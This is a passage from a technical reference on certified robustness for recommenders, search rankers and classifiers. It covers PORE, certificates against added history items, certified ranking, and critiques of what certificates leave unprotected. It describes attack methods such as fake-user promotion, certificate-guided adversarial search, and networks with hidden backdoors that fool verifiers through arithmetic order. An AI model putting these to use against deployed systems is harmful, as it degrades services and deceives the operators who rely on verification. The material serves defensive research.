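*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* appears to be the only direct successor to PORE so far. It replaces sampling a fixed number of users with the random deletion used against injected nodes in graphs. Each user's whole row disappears with probability p_n, and individual ratings disappear with probability p_e. If a fake user gives at most t ratings, all trace of e fake users vanishes with probability

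(p_n + (1 − p_n)p_e^t)^e.

The method then compares the protected items with their rivals in the same way as PORE. At three fake users, its certified precision is 0.081 against PORE's 0.056, but the newer certificate assumes that each fake user rates at most ten films, whereas PORE's holds for any number. Jia and colleagues had themselves suggested such a limit to get stronger guarantees, because an account that rates thousands of items is easy to spot.

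The limit on ratings per fake user helps only if the noise deletes most ratings. With p_e = 0.5, all ten of a fake user's ratings disappear in about one in a thousand samples, so nearly all the protection comes from deleting whole users. With p_e = 0.9, all ten disappear 35% of the time, but the base recommender must learn from a tenth of the remaining users' ratings.

Other kinds of robustness proof predate PORE, which Jia and colleagues call the first framework for provably robust recommender systems. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami drew on prediction markets and on learning algorithms that limit each participant's influence and adjust the limit over time. Their Influence Limiter is provably robust against a bounded number of fake raters, but it can discard information from genuine ones. According to IGERT, a US graduate training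 programme, they proved that any algorithm robust against n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n information from each genuine rater.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* also limits damage instead of guaranteeing particular outputs. Its protocol helps users decide whom to interact with, and bounds the harm that malicious users can do to each honest user, however many users there are. PORE certifies how many items in a given user's list will stay the same, for any base algorithm, which neither of these approaches does.

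### Where the guarantee stops

PORE's certificate requires clean data because its theorem starts from a matrix M without the attack and covers up to e rows added to it. If M already contains fake users, the theorem still bounds the effect of adding more, but the certificate may protect recommendations that an attacker has already corrupted. Jia and colleagues suggest using a matrix sampled from the clean data distribution, but an open platform may not have a group of users it knows to be genuine.

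The budget of fake users is also small. An attacker may control half of a user's votes with about 0.7n/s fake users. That is three for MovieLens-100k at s = 200 and eight for MovieLens-1M at s = 500. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that r may fall to zero when a large share of users are fake, and they leave certificates for that case as an open problem.

Training takes a lot of computation. The researchers found that training time is proportional to both s, the number of users each base recommender trains on, and T, the number of base recommenders. At the default settings for MovieLens-100k, 100,000 recommenders each train on about a fifth of the users, which is roughly 21,000 times the work of training one ordinary recommender. The base recommenders can train in parallel, but the total work is hard to reduce because this multiple equals the number of votes each user receives, and the bounds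 on the item probabilities need many votes per user. A live platform would also have to repeat the training as new ratings arrive.

The most important gap is promotion, where an attacker tries to get one chosen item into users' lists. This attacker can give the item every vote they control, while an untargeted attacker has to divide the votes among many rival items, which weakens the attack. At s = 200 on MovieLens-100k, one fake user may control 21% of a user's votes, more than the one eleventh (about 9%) that guarantees an item a place in a list of ten. The theorem therefore cannot rule out that a single fake user gets a chosen film into every list.

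Smaller samples would help against one fake account but not against many. If 0.05% of users are fake, as in the smallest *IndirectAD* attack, about 22% of samples of 500 users contain at least one of them. Jia and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, for which they propose certifying an upper limit on how many genuine users would see the promoted item.

### Defences without certificates

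Against promotion, operators have to use empirical defences, which Zhang and colleagues divide mainly into fraudster detection and adversarial training.

Detection methods flag accounts that behave unlike genuine ones. One common measure takes the distance between a user's score for an item and the item's average score, then divides it by the number of ratings the item has. Averaged over all the items the user rated, this value tends to be high for attackers, who give extreme scores to items that few others have rated. Another measure is the similarity between a user's ratings and those of the most similar users, which tends to be low for attackers. However, an attacker who knows the measures can choose ratings that avoid detection.

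Newer detectors rely less on fixed measures. LoRec uses a large language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents LoRec as an example of how large language models can help against poisoning.

Adversarial training for recommenders usually perturbs the model's parameters instead of its inputs, since a small change to a user or item ID has no meaning. The system then learns to rank well even when its weights are slightly wrong. Another approach makes the training loss less sensitive to extreme ratings. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) tested one such method on MovieLens-100k against fake users who tried to suppress an item, and the item's average predicted rating hardly changed.

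Zhang and colleagues compared several defences on MIND, a dataset of news reading, under a "bandwagon" attack, in which fake users choose popular items along with the promoted one to look normal. They tested matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and item, and SASRec, which predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones. In the table, the promoted item's score rises when it appears in more users' top 20 or ranks higher there. The last column gives the percentage of users whose first recommendation after the attack was already in their list before it.

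| System | Defence | Type | Promoted item's score | First recommendation already listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | None | – | 0.055 | 70.6 |
| Matrix factorization | GraphRfi | Detection | 0.050 | 61.0 |
| Matrix factorization | LLM4Dec | Detection with a language model | 0.025 | 65.1 |
| Matrix factorization | PamaCF | Adversarial training | 0.006 | 96.3 |
| SASRec | None | – | 0.083 | 60.6 |
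| SASRec | LLM4Dec | Detection with a language model | 0.060 | 81.3 |
| SASRec | LoRec | Detection with a language model | 0.003 | 76.3 |
| SASRec | ADVTrain | Adversarial training | 0.104 | 71.0 |

The best defence for each model reduces the promoted item's score by about 90% for matrix factorization and 96% for SASRec, without lowering the quality of the recommendations. Adversarial training works best for matrix factorization but makes promotion slightly more successful in SASRec. The comparison uses a single standard attack that was not designed to defeat these defences, and such tests have often made image classifiers look more robust than they were.

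Zhang and colleagues left certified methods out of the comparison, saying they work only for factorization machines, one type of model. That reason does not apply to PORE, which can use matrix factorization or SASRec as its base algorithm. PORE could also be combined with the detector, because its theorem holds for any base algorithm, including one that gives suspicious users less weight. The certificate would still cover only a handful of fake users. The detector might stop larger attacks and the promotion of single items, but without a guarantee.

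## Guarantees for a user's history and for search rankings

PORE protects against poisoning by fake accounts. In an evasion attack, an attacker might instead add items to a user's viewing history or edit a web page that a search engine ranks. Certificates exist for both cases, though the one for user histories covers a single prediction rather than a list.

### Adding items to a user's history

A factorization machine is a recommendation model for long lists of yes-or-no features, such as who the user is, which item is under consideration and which items the user has already viewed. Each feature x_i is 1 or 0, and the score is

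f(x) = w_0 + Σ w_i x_i + Σ ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i x_j,

where the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≤ j. Feature i has a weight w_i and a short vector v_i, and the inner product ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ gives the effect of features i and j occurring together. The model predicts "yes", meaning that the user will want the item, when the score is above zero.

*Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations for Factorization Machines* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) presented the first certificate for these models. The attacker may add up to q items to the user's history but cannot delete any or change other features.

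Each added item j has an effect of its own, which depends only on features already present:

p_j = w_j + Σ ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i.

If these were the only effects, the worst attack would simply add the q most harmful items. But added items also interact with one another, so the harm from one depends on which others the attacker chooses. Liu and colleagues link this choice to the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and approximate the worst case from both sides:

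- A bound picks the most harmful individual effects and the most harmful interactions separately, even if no single set of q items has them all. If the prediction survives this, it has a certificate.
- A greedy search adds whichever item does the most harm, then repeats until the prediction changes or the budget runs out. If the prediction changes, the search has proved that it is not robust.

Suppose the prediction is "yes" and the attacker may add two of three items, A, B and C. Each item's own effect on the score, including its interaction with itself, is −1.0 for A, −0.8 for B and −0.3 for C.

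| Items added | Sum of own effects | Interaction | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.8 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| A and C | −1.3 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| B and C | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

The bound combines the individual effects of A and B with the interaction between B and C, which gives −2.5. The greedy search starts with A, the most harmful single item, then adds C, for a change of −1.4. A score above 2.5 is therefore certified robust, and a score of 1.4 or less is proved vulnerable. Scores in between are undecided. At 1.6, adding B and C would change the prediction, but the greedy search misses this attack. At 2.0, no attack works, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

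The 2020 experiments showed that ordinary factorization machines were fragile. On Frappe, a dataset of which apps people used and in what circumstances, adding two random items changed 1.44% of predictions, while adding two greedily chosen items changed 35.44%. With three items, the greedy search changed 62.71% of predictions on Frappe and 54.25% on a dataset of Amazon reviews. At most about 37% of the Frappe predictions could therefore have been certified against three added items, and the certified share against four was close to zero.

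Robust training replaces the score in the loss with the worst score that the bound allows. The table shows how many added items the certificates cover on average, before and after this training.

| Dataset | Items covered, ordinary training | Accuracy (%) | Items covered, robust training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frappe | 1.60 | 93.88 | 5.26 | 92.58 |
| Amazon | 1.81 | 74.62 | 7.44 | 73.49 |
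| Yelp | 1.56 | 80.44 | 3.36 | 78.73 |

An earlier robust training method reached an average of 3.87 on Frappe, even though it assumes small continuous noise in the features and a yes-or-no feature can't change by a small amount. Training against a larger budget increases the average further. On Frappe, raising the budget from one added item to four increased the average from 4.46 to 6.64 and lowered accuracy from 92.82% to 91.58%.

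These certificates cover a yes-or-no prediction about one item. A recommended list depends on the order of many items' scores, which Liu and colleagues did not certify. For a factorization machine, the order of two items is easier to certify than a single prediction. Both candidates are scored for the same user and history, so the interactions within the history cancel when we subtract one score from the other. If each candidate is a single feature, adding item j to the history changes the gap between candidates a and b by ⟨v_j, v_a − v_b⟩, whatever else the attacker adds. The worst case is therefore the q most harmful additions. An item is sure to stay in a list of ten if fewer than ten rivals could outscore it after q additions.

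Many newer recommenders process a user's history as a sequence, and their output can depend heavily on the last few items. *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training* (2023) addresses this with adversarial training. *FINEST* (2024) instead fine-tunes the model to keep its rankings stable when a few interactions in the training data change, but neither method provides a certificate.

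### Keeping edited pages out of the top results

Search engines often work in two stages. A fast method finds perhaps 100 candidate documents, and a neural network then scores each one for relevance to the query. Website owners have a reason to edit their text so that it scores higher. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) defined a guarantee against such edits, certified top-K robustness, in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. A ranked list has this guarantee if no edit within the allowed limit can move a document from below position K into the top K.

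This guarantees against promotion, an attack that PORE does not rule out for recommenders. The guarantee also holds if many authors edit their pages at once, because each edited page still scores below the document at position K, whose text has not changed. It does not cover edits to the top K documents, which could change their order.

The budget of Wu and colleagues lets an attacker replace every word in a document, but only with synonyms from a fixed list. Their method, CertDR, adapts the smoothing certificate for synonyms from classification to ranking. Instead of counting votes, it averages the scores of the randomly altered copies, which lie between 0 and 1. For each word, take the smallest overlap between its replacement set and that of any synonym. If o is the product of these overlaps over the whole document, an attack can raise its average score by at most 1 − o. The list is therefore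 certified when

average score at position K − average score at position K + 1 > the largest value of 1 − o among the documents below K.

Only these two scores matter because every document further down starts with an even lower one.

Long documents are harder to certify with this method. If every word had an overlap of 99%, an attack could raise the score of a 58-word passage by up to 0.44, and that of a 1,129-word document by almost 1. These are the average lengths in the two collections that Wu and colleagues tested, both from MS MARCO, a dataset built from real Bing queries. A long document can therefore be certified only if nearly all its words either have no synonyms or have the same replacement set as their synonyms.

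The table shows the percentage of 200 test queries with a certificate. BERT is a neural language model, and BM25 is a classic formula based on matching words.

| K | Documents, BM25 | Documents, BERT | Passages, BM25 | Passages, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 13.0 | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

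When BERT ranks passages, twice as many queries have a certificate at K = 5 as at K = 4. The certificate depends on the gap in scores just below position K, so a longer list can be easier to protect if it ends at a large gap.

Each certificate holds with 95% confidence, much less than the 99.9% common in image classification. Across 200 queries, up to ten certificates could therefore be false on average, and BERT's 3.0% on documents at K = 10 is only six queries. The statistical test is conservative, so the real error rate is probably lower, but percentages this small are still weak evidence.

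Smoothing also makes the search results worse. A common measure, MRR@10, is the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, counting zero if none is in the top ten. On documents, it fell from 0.443 for the original BERT ranker to 0.364 for the smoothed ranker trained on randomly altered text, and to 0.226 without that training.

### Masking words instead of swapping them

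*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows any replacement words but limits how many words an attacker may change, because a search engine cannot force attackers to use its list of synonyms. Its ranker averages a document's scores over copies with random words masked. As in other masking certificates, the attack can affect only the copies that leave a changed word unmasked. If these make up a share Δ of all copies, the average score can rise by at most βΔ, where β is the average score of the affected copies after the attack.

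RobustMask certifies over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their words. It also reports certified top-ten robustness for 58% of queries, compared with 9.5% for CertDR. Those two figures are for different attack budgets, since CertDR lets the attacker change every word, but only to a listed synonym.

RobustMask's proof has a more serious problem. The printed theorem multiplies βΔ by the probability of drawing one particular set of visible words, but the calculation of Δ already accounts for that probability, so the theorem's limit on the rise in score is far too small. For example, in a two-word document with one word visible at a time, a ranker might give a score of 1 when the attacker's word is visible and 0 otherwise. Changing one word then raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, but the printed theorem limits the rise to 0.25, even with β at its maximum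 of 1.

The method also estimates β by masking the original document, although an attacker would choose words that make β as large as possible. Setting β to 1 and dropping the extra factor gives a valid rule, in which the gap between positions K and K + 1 must exceed Δ. For a 58-word passage, the required gaps are:

| Words changed | 60% masked | 90% masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
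| 17 (about 30%) | nearly 1 | 0.89 |

Neighbouring results would rarely differ by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, especially when the ranker sees only six words of each passage. The certification procedure printed in the paper uses the faulty limit, so RobustMask's certified percentages are unreliable until someone recomputes them.

The tests against actual attacks do not depend on the theorem. On TREC DL 2019, a set of 43 queries with detailed relevance judgements, stuffing a passage with the query's keywords succeeded against an undefended BERT ranker 92.9% of the time. Masking 60% of the words reduced this to 33.3%. For PRADA, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, masking reduced the success rate from 78.6% to 33.3%, and adversarial training reduced it slightly further, to 31.0%. These attacks changed at most 5% of the text. On MS MARCO passages, masking lowered MRR@10, a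 measure of ranking quality, only from 0.343 to 0.341, while CertDR scored 0.319.

Language models now often take search results as input. For this setting, *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far corrupted documents can shift the combined input to the model, rather than protecting a document's rank.

### Limiting unwanted items on average

Some recommenders come with a different kind of guarantee, which limits how often users see items they do not want. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, built one from the "Not Interested" button on video platforms. A model estimates how likely each user is to flag each video, and the system removes videos whose estimated risk is too high. The guarantee comes from the way the system chooses the cut-off, a method called conformal risk control:

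1. Take past data from n users and set a target α for the average share of flagged videos in a list.
2. For each possible cut-off, calculate R, the average share of flagged videos that these users would have had in their lists.
3. Choose the least strict cut-off for which (n × R + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With 999 users and a target of 2%, R can be at most about 1.9%. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a new user who flags everything. The expected share for a new user is then at most 2%, however poor the risk model is, if the new user comes from the same population as the earlier ones.

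Removing videos can leave the list too short, so the system fills the gaps with videos that the user has already seen and did not flag. In data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, users flagged 0.11% of repeated videos the second time, which was enough to break the guarantee in a test without further filtering. The guarantee held again when the system reused only videos that the user had spent some time watching.

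An average guarantee gives little assurance about any one user. A system could meet a 2% target by giving one user in fifty a list of only unwanted videos and everyone else none. A PORE certificate, by contrast, applies to a specific user and covers the worst attack within the budget. The proxy certificates for randomized smoothing also hold only on average, but they account for an attacker who changes each input. Conformal risk control assumes there is no attacker, since people who flag videos strategically do not behave like the users the guarantee is meant to protect.

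### Coordinated "Not Interested" clicks

*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, March 2026) examines what a coordinated group could do to such a system. The group uses real accounts and an ordinary button, and the platform recalculates the cut-off without retraining its recommender.

Suppose 1,000 users set the cut-off, the target is 2%, and ten of them flag everything they see. Those ten add one percentage point to the average, so the system has to filter more strictly for everyone to keep the other 990 users' average at about 1%. The guarantee still holds, because honest users see fewer unwanted videos than the target allows, but they also lose many videos they would have liked. Ten users who flagged nothing would have the opposite but much smaller effect, and the honest users' average could rise to about 2.02%.

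The most damaging strategy in the simulations was to flag videos that the system considered safe, because only a very strict cut-off removes them. De Toni and colleagues measured the damage with recall and nDCG, which is higher when relevant items are near the top of a list. One percent of users, about 40 people, reduced nDCG for everyone else by up to 20%. When only 0.2% of users each flagged a tenth of the videos they saw, nDCG fell by about 10% and recall by about 60%. In one test, up to 80% of the recommended videos were repeats.

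This strategy requires knowing the platform's internal risk scores, but a group can flag the most-liked videos without inside information. With the same 0.2% of users, this simpler strategy reduced nDCG by about 2% and recall by about 10%. The experiments replayed data from Kuaishou with simulated groups, so the damage on a live platform could be larger or smaller.

The group could not suppress videos with a chosen tag. When its members flagged only those videos, the tag lost no more exposure than when they flagged the same number of random videos. The calculation uses the number of videos users flag but ignores which ones they flag, so the stricter cut-off applies to every tag.

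De Toni and colleagues propose calculating a separate cut-off for each user from that user's own clicks, so other people's clicks don't affect it. Under the strongest attack, this raised nDCG by 0.3 and recall by 0.4, on scales from 0 to 1, and removed about 99% of the repeats. But by the formula above, a 2% target requires at least 49 past records for each user, and a new user has none. The guarantee is still an average, now over one person's recommendations, and it relies on that person's tastes staying the same.

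## What a certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer stays the same for any change within a set budget. The answer may still be wrong, and an attacker may already have altered the input. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and that the word "guarantee" may give operators false confidence.

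### Certified wrong answers

As Cullen and colleagues point out, the proof behind a certified radius concerns the nearest change of class, though researchers often describe the radius as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example. If the input is clean and the model is right, the nearest change of class may well be an adversarial example. If an attacker has already fooled the model, the nearest change may lead back to the correct class or to another wrong one, and the certificate looks the same in all these cases.

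The linear classifier from the start of this reference shows how an attacked input can still receive a valid certificate. At (1, 1) its score is 5, the class is "positive" and the l2 radius is 1. An attacker who moves the input 1.5 straight across the boundary reaches (0.1, −0.2), where the score is −2.5. The class is now "negative", with a valid certified radius of 0.5.

Cullen and colleagues' extreme case is a smoothed classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes for every possible input. With σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of about 0.34, whatever it contains. (A constant classifier can also have an excellent average certified radius.)

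### What an operator can conclude

The constant classifier has low certified accuracy because the certified class must also be correct. With ten equally common classes, it scores 10%. Certified accuracy also limits the errors an attacker can cause, provided the attacker starts from clean inputs like those in the test set and stays within the budget. The critique doesn't affect this result, since it applies to live systems, where nobody knows the true labels.

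A certificate computed on an input that may already have been attacked can still rule out that a small attack changed the answer. Suppose attackers can change an input by at most 0.5, and the input that arrives has a certified radius above 0.5. The clean original must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. Any attack within that limit therefore made no difference to the answer. For attacks in general, Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. In the linear example, the radius of 0.5 correctly rules out that a smaller attack changed the answer, but the actual attack was three times the radius.

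A certificate covers only attacks within a set limit, so the operator has to know the attacker's limits, which is rarely possible. An attacker may also make a different kind of change from the one the certificate covers. For example, rotating a photograph slightly alters many pixels and can exceed any certified l2 radius. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker with an l-infinity budget but derives an l2 certificate, and warns that this certificate does not fully protect against l-infinity attacks. PORE's guarantee against poisoning similarly requires rating data that was clean to begin with.

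Certified detection addresses the operator's problem more directly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies this approach for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch. If a clean image has a detection certificate, every harmful patched version of it triggers a warning. Some harmless images also trigger warnings. The absence of a warning does not guarantee that an image is free of harmful patches, because the operator cannot know whether the clean original had a certificate.

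### Large changes that carry their own certificates

An operator cannot rely on small certified radii to reveal attacked inputs. Many adversarial examples lie close to a class boundary and so have small radii, but *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can avoid this by moving the image well past the boundary. In one of the paper's examples, an ImageNet photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, and the attacked version had a radius of 0.24 for the wrong class. Two certified regions with different classes cannot overlap, so if both certificates are true, the attack changed the image by at least 0.37 in l2 norm.

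A large change to an image can still be hard to see. The Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, searches for an altered image whose noisy copies the model mostly assigns to one wrong class. It penalises three kinds of visible change: rough patterns, large shifts in average colour, and different changes to the red, green and blue values. The result often resembles soft shading across the picture. To show that the changes are hard to see, Ghiasi and colleagues provide example images but no test on human viewers.

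The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked images under randomized smoothing.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images have larger certified radii than the natural ones, so a filter for small radii would remove more natural images than attacked ones. On ImageNet with more noise, the attacked images have smaller radii, and a filter might help. However, the ImageNet attack used only ten target classes to save computation, and trying more might have produced larger radii.

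Interval-based certificates have the same weakness. With small CIFAR-10 networks trained using CROWN-IBP at 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only about 28% of natural images received the right label with one.

The attacks exceed the budget, so none of these certificates is false. But a large radius is not evidence that a label is correct. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal an operator can act on.

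### Published radii as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller changes. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses the radius at every point it visits:

1. While the class is still correct, the certificate shows that no adversarial example lies within the radius. The attack therefore jumps just beyond it, in the direction that most reduces the top class's lead.
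2. Once the class has changed, the certificate shows how far the attack can move back towards the original without losing the wrong class. Repeating this step shrinks the change.

Against smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5, the new attack's median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for PGD, and it found the smallest change of any method for 87% of the images. On ImageNet at the same noise level, its median was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for PGD, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the ImageNet gap may come from leaving out harder images.

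Every successful change still lay outside the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, these changes were typically about 56% larger than the radius, so the certificates were not far from the best possible.

Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping radii confidential. An operator would have to hide the vote shares too, since anyone who knows them and σ can calculate the radius. Secrecy makes sense for a service whose model is also secret, but it does little against the white-box attacker that most certificates assume, because that attacker can run the certification procedure independently.

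### When the correct answer changes

A certified radius can also be too large. If an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5 within that radius, the certificate guarantees that the model will still classify it as a 3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) calls this excessive invariance.

One tested model had 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. Pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so an attacker with this budget can raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6. A model that rounds each pixel to black or white would give the same output as before, but a person looking at the faded digit may see a new shape. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

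To make the altered digits, a program started with 100 test images. For each one, it found the closest image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

| Altered digits, budget 0.4 | People agreed on a new label | Model matched the human label |
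|---|---|---|
| Made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| Edited by hand | 88% | 12% |

The model kept the original label for 96% of the digits made by the program, much as its certificate guaranteed. The model's certified accuracy of 87% was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the right answer.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST's clean, centred digits include nothing like these altered images. Adversarially trained models had the same fault, and training against larger budgets made it worse. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but the models trained against large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended model did.

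A smaller budget would not fully solve this, because the right size depends on the input and the direction of the change. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same l2 size is barely visible. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid the conflict, but finding one is as hard as classification itself, because a program could use it to label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

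Certified l2 radii on ImageNet are around 1 to 3, far below 19, so this is still mostly a future problem for photographs. Certificates for short prompts are already close to the limit.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. A computed radius can therefore be slightly larger than the true one, and adversarial examples may exist in the gap between the two. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched this gap by moving an input along the shortest route towards the decision boundary, stopping at the edge of the computed radius, and then trying thousands of neighbouring values.

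Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits have an exact formula for the certified radius, yet up to 23% of images had adversarial examples inside that radius. The neural network tests started from a known adversarial example and checked whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to its distance from the original image, which a sound verifier must not do. Beta-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a very small network, and a solver based on integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 on a larger one. Randomized smoothing failed for up to 21% of images, although its permitted error was 0.1%.

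These rates are weak evidence about certificates at a fixed budget, because the tests deliberately used radii at the boundary. The researchers also measured the size of each attack's change with rounded arithmetic, which can slightly underestimate it. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the size instead, the highest success rate on the linear digit classifiers fell from 23% to 0.16%.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every certified radius does not reliably correct for rounding error. The error depends on the size of the numbers and the number of operations, and Jin and colleagues could construct linear classifiers for which a margin of 0.1 was too small.

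Interval arithmetic with outward rounding accounts for floating-point error in a certified radius. Each number becomes an interval, and every operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. In standard double precision, for example, the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly, so 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0. With outward rounding, the sum becomes the interval from 2^53 to 2^53 + 2, and the final result runs from 0 to 2, which contains the correct answer, 1. A program that calculates a radius this way and reports the lower end never overstates the radius. In tests on random linear classifiers, the success rate of the attack that exploits rounding errors fell to zero.

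Rounding in the network itself can also invalidate a certificate. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a sound verifier for the exact network can be wrong about the deployed one. For example, a verifier that calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 in that order needs no rounding and correctly returns 1. A deployed network that adds the same numbers in a different order may get 0, which is outside the verified range. On parallel hardware, the order can vary from run to run.

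Szász and colleagues built networks with a hidden backdoor that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor, so the main danger is a network from an untrusted supplier. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies at random. Fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, may make it possible to verify the network as it actually runs.

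### Standards and practical use

Documented uses of robustness certificates in live or regulated systems in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, though companies may use them without saying so publicly. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research projects in the field remained at low technology readiness. They suggested a shared, audited code library like OpenDP, which provides checked implementations of differential privacy.

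They also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They reply that operators who believe they have a guarantee may neglect other defences. This is a prediction about behaviour, and they call for research on how users understand such claims. Security frameworks already require more than a single proof. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 27001, the international information security standard, both call for continuous monitoring of risks.

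The most directly relevant standard is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), whose second part covers mathematical proof. It states that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it requires formal analysis. To prove that a network can handle noisy inputs, developers must state a stability property and the range of inputs and outputs it covers. The property must hold throughout that range, not just on a set of examples. The standard also warns that a guarantee around one test input does not extend to others.

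In aviation, "certification" means official approval of a product, and a robustness proof could be part of the evidence. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help meet some of the agency's objectives for machine learning, including stability and robustness. It does not recommend any specific method or tool.

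A joint committee of the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's working group page gave 31 December 2026.
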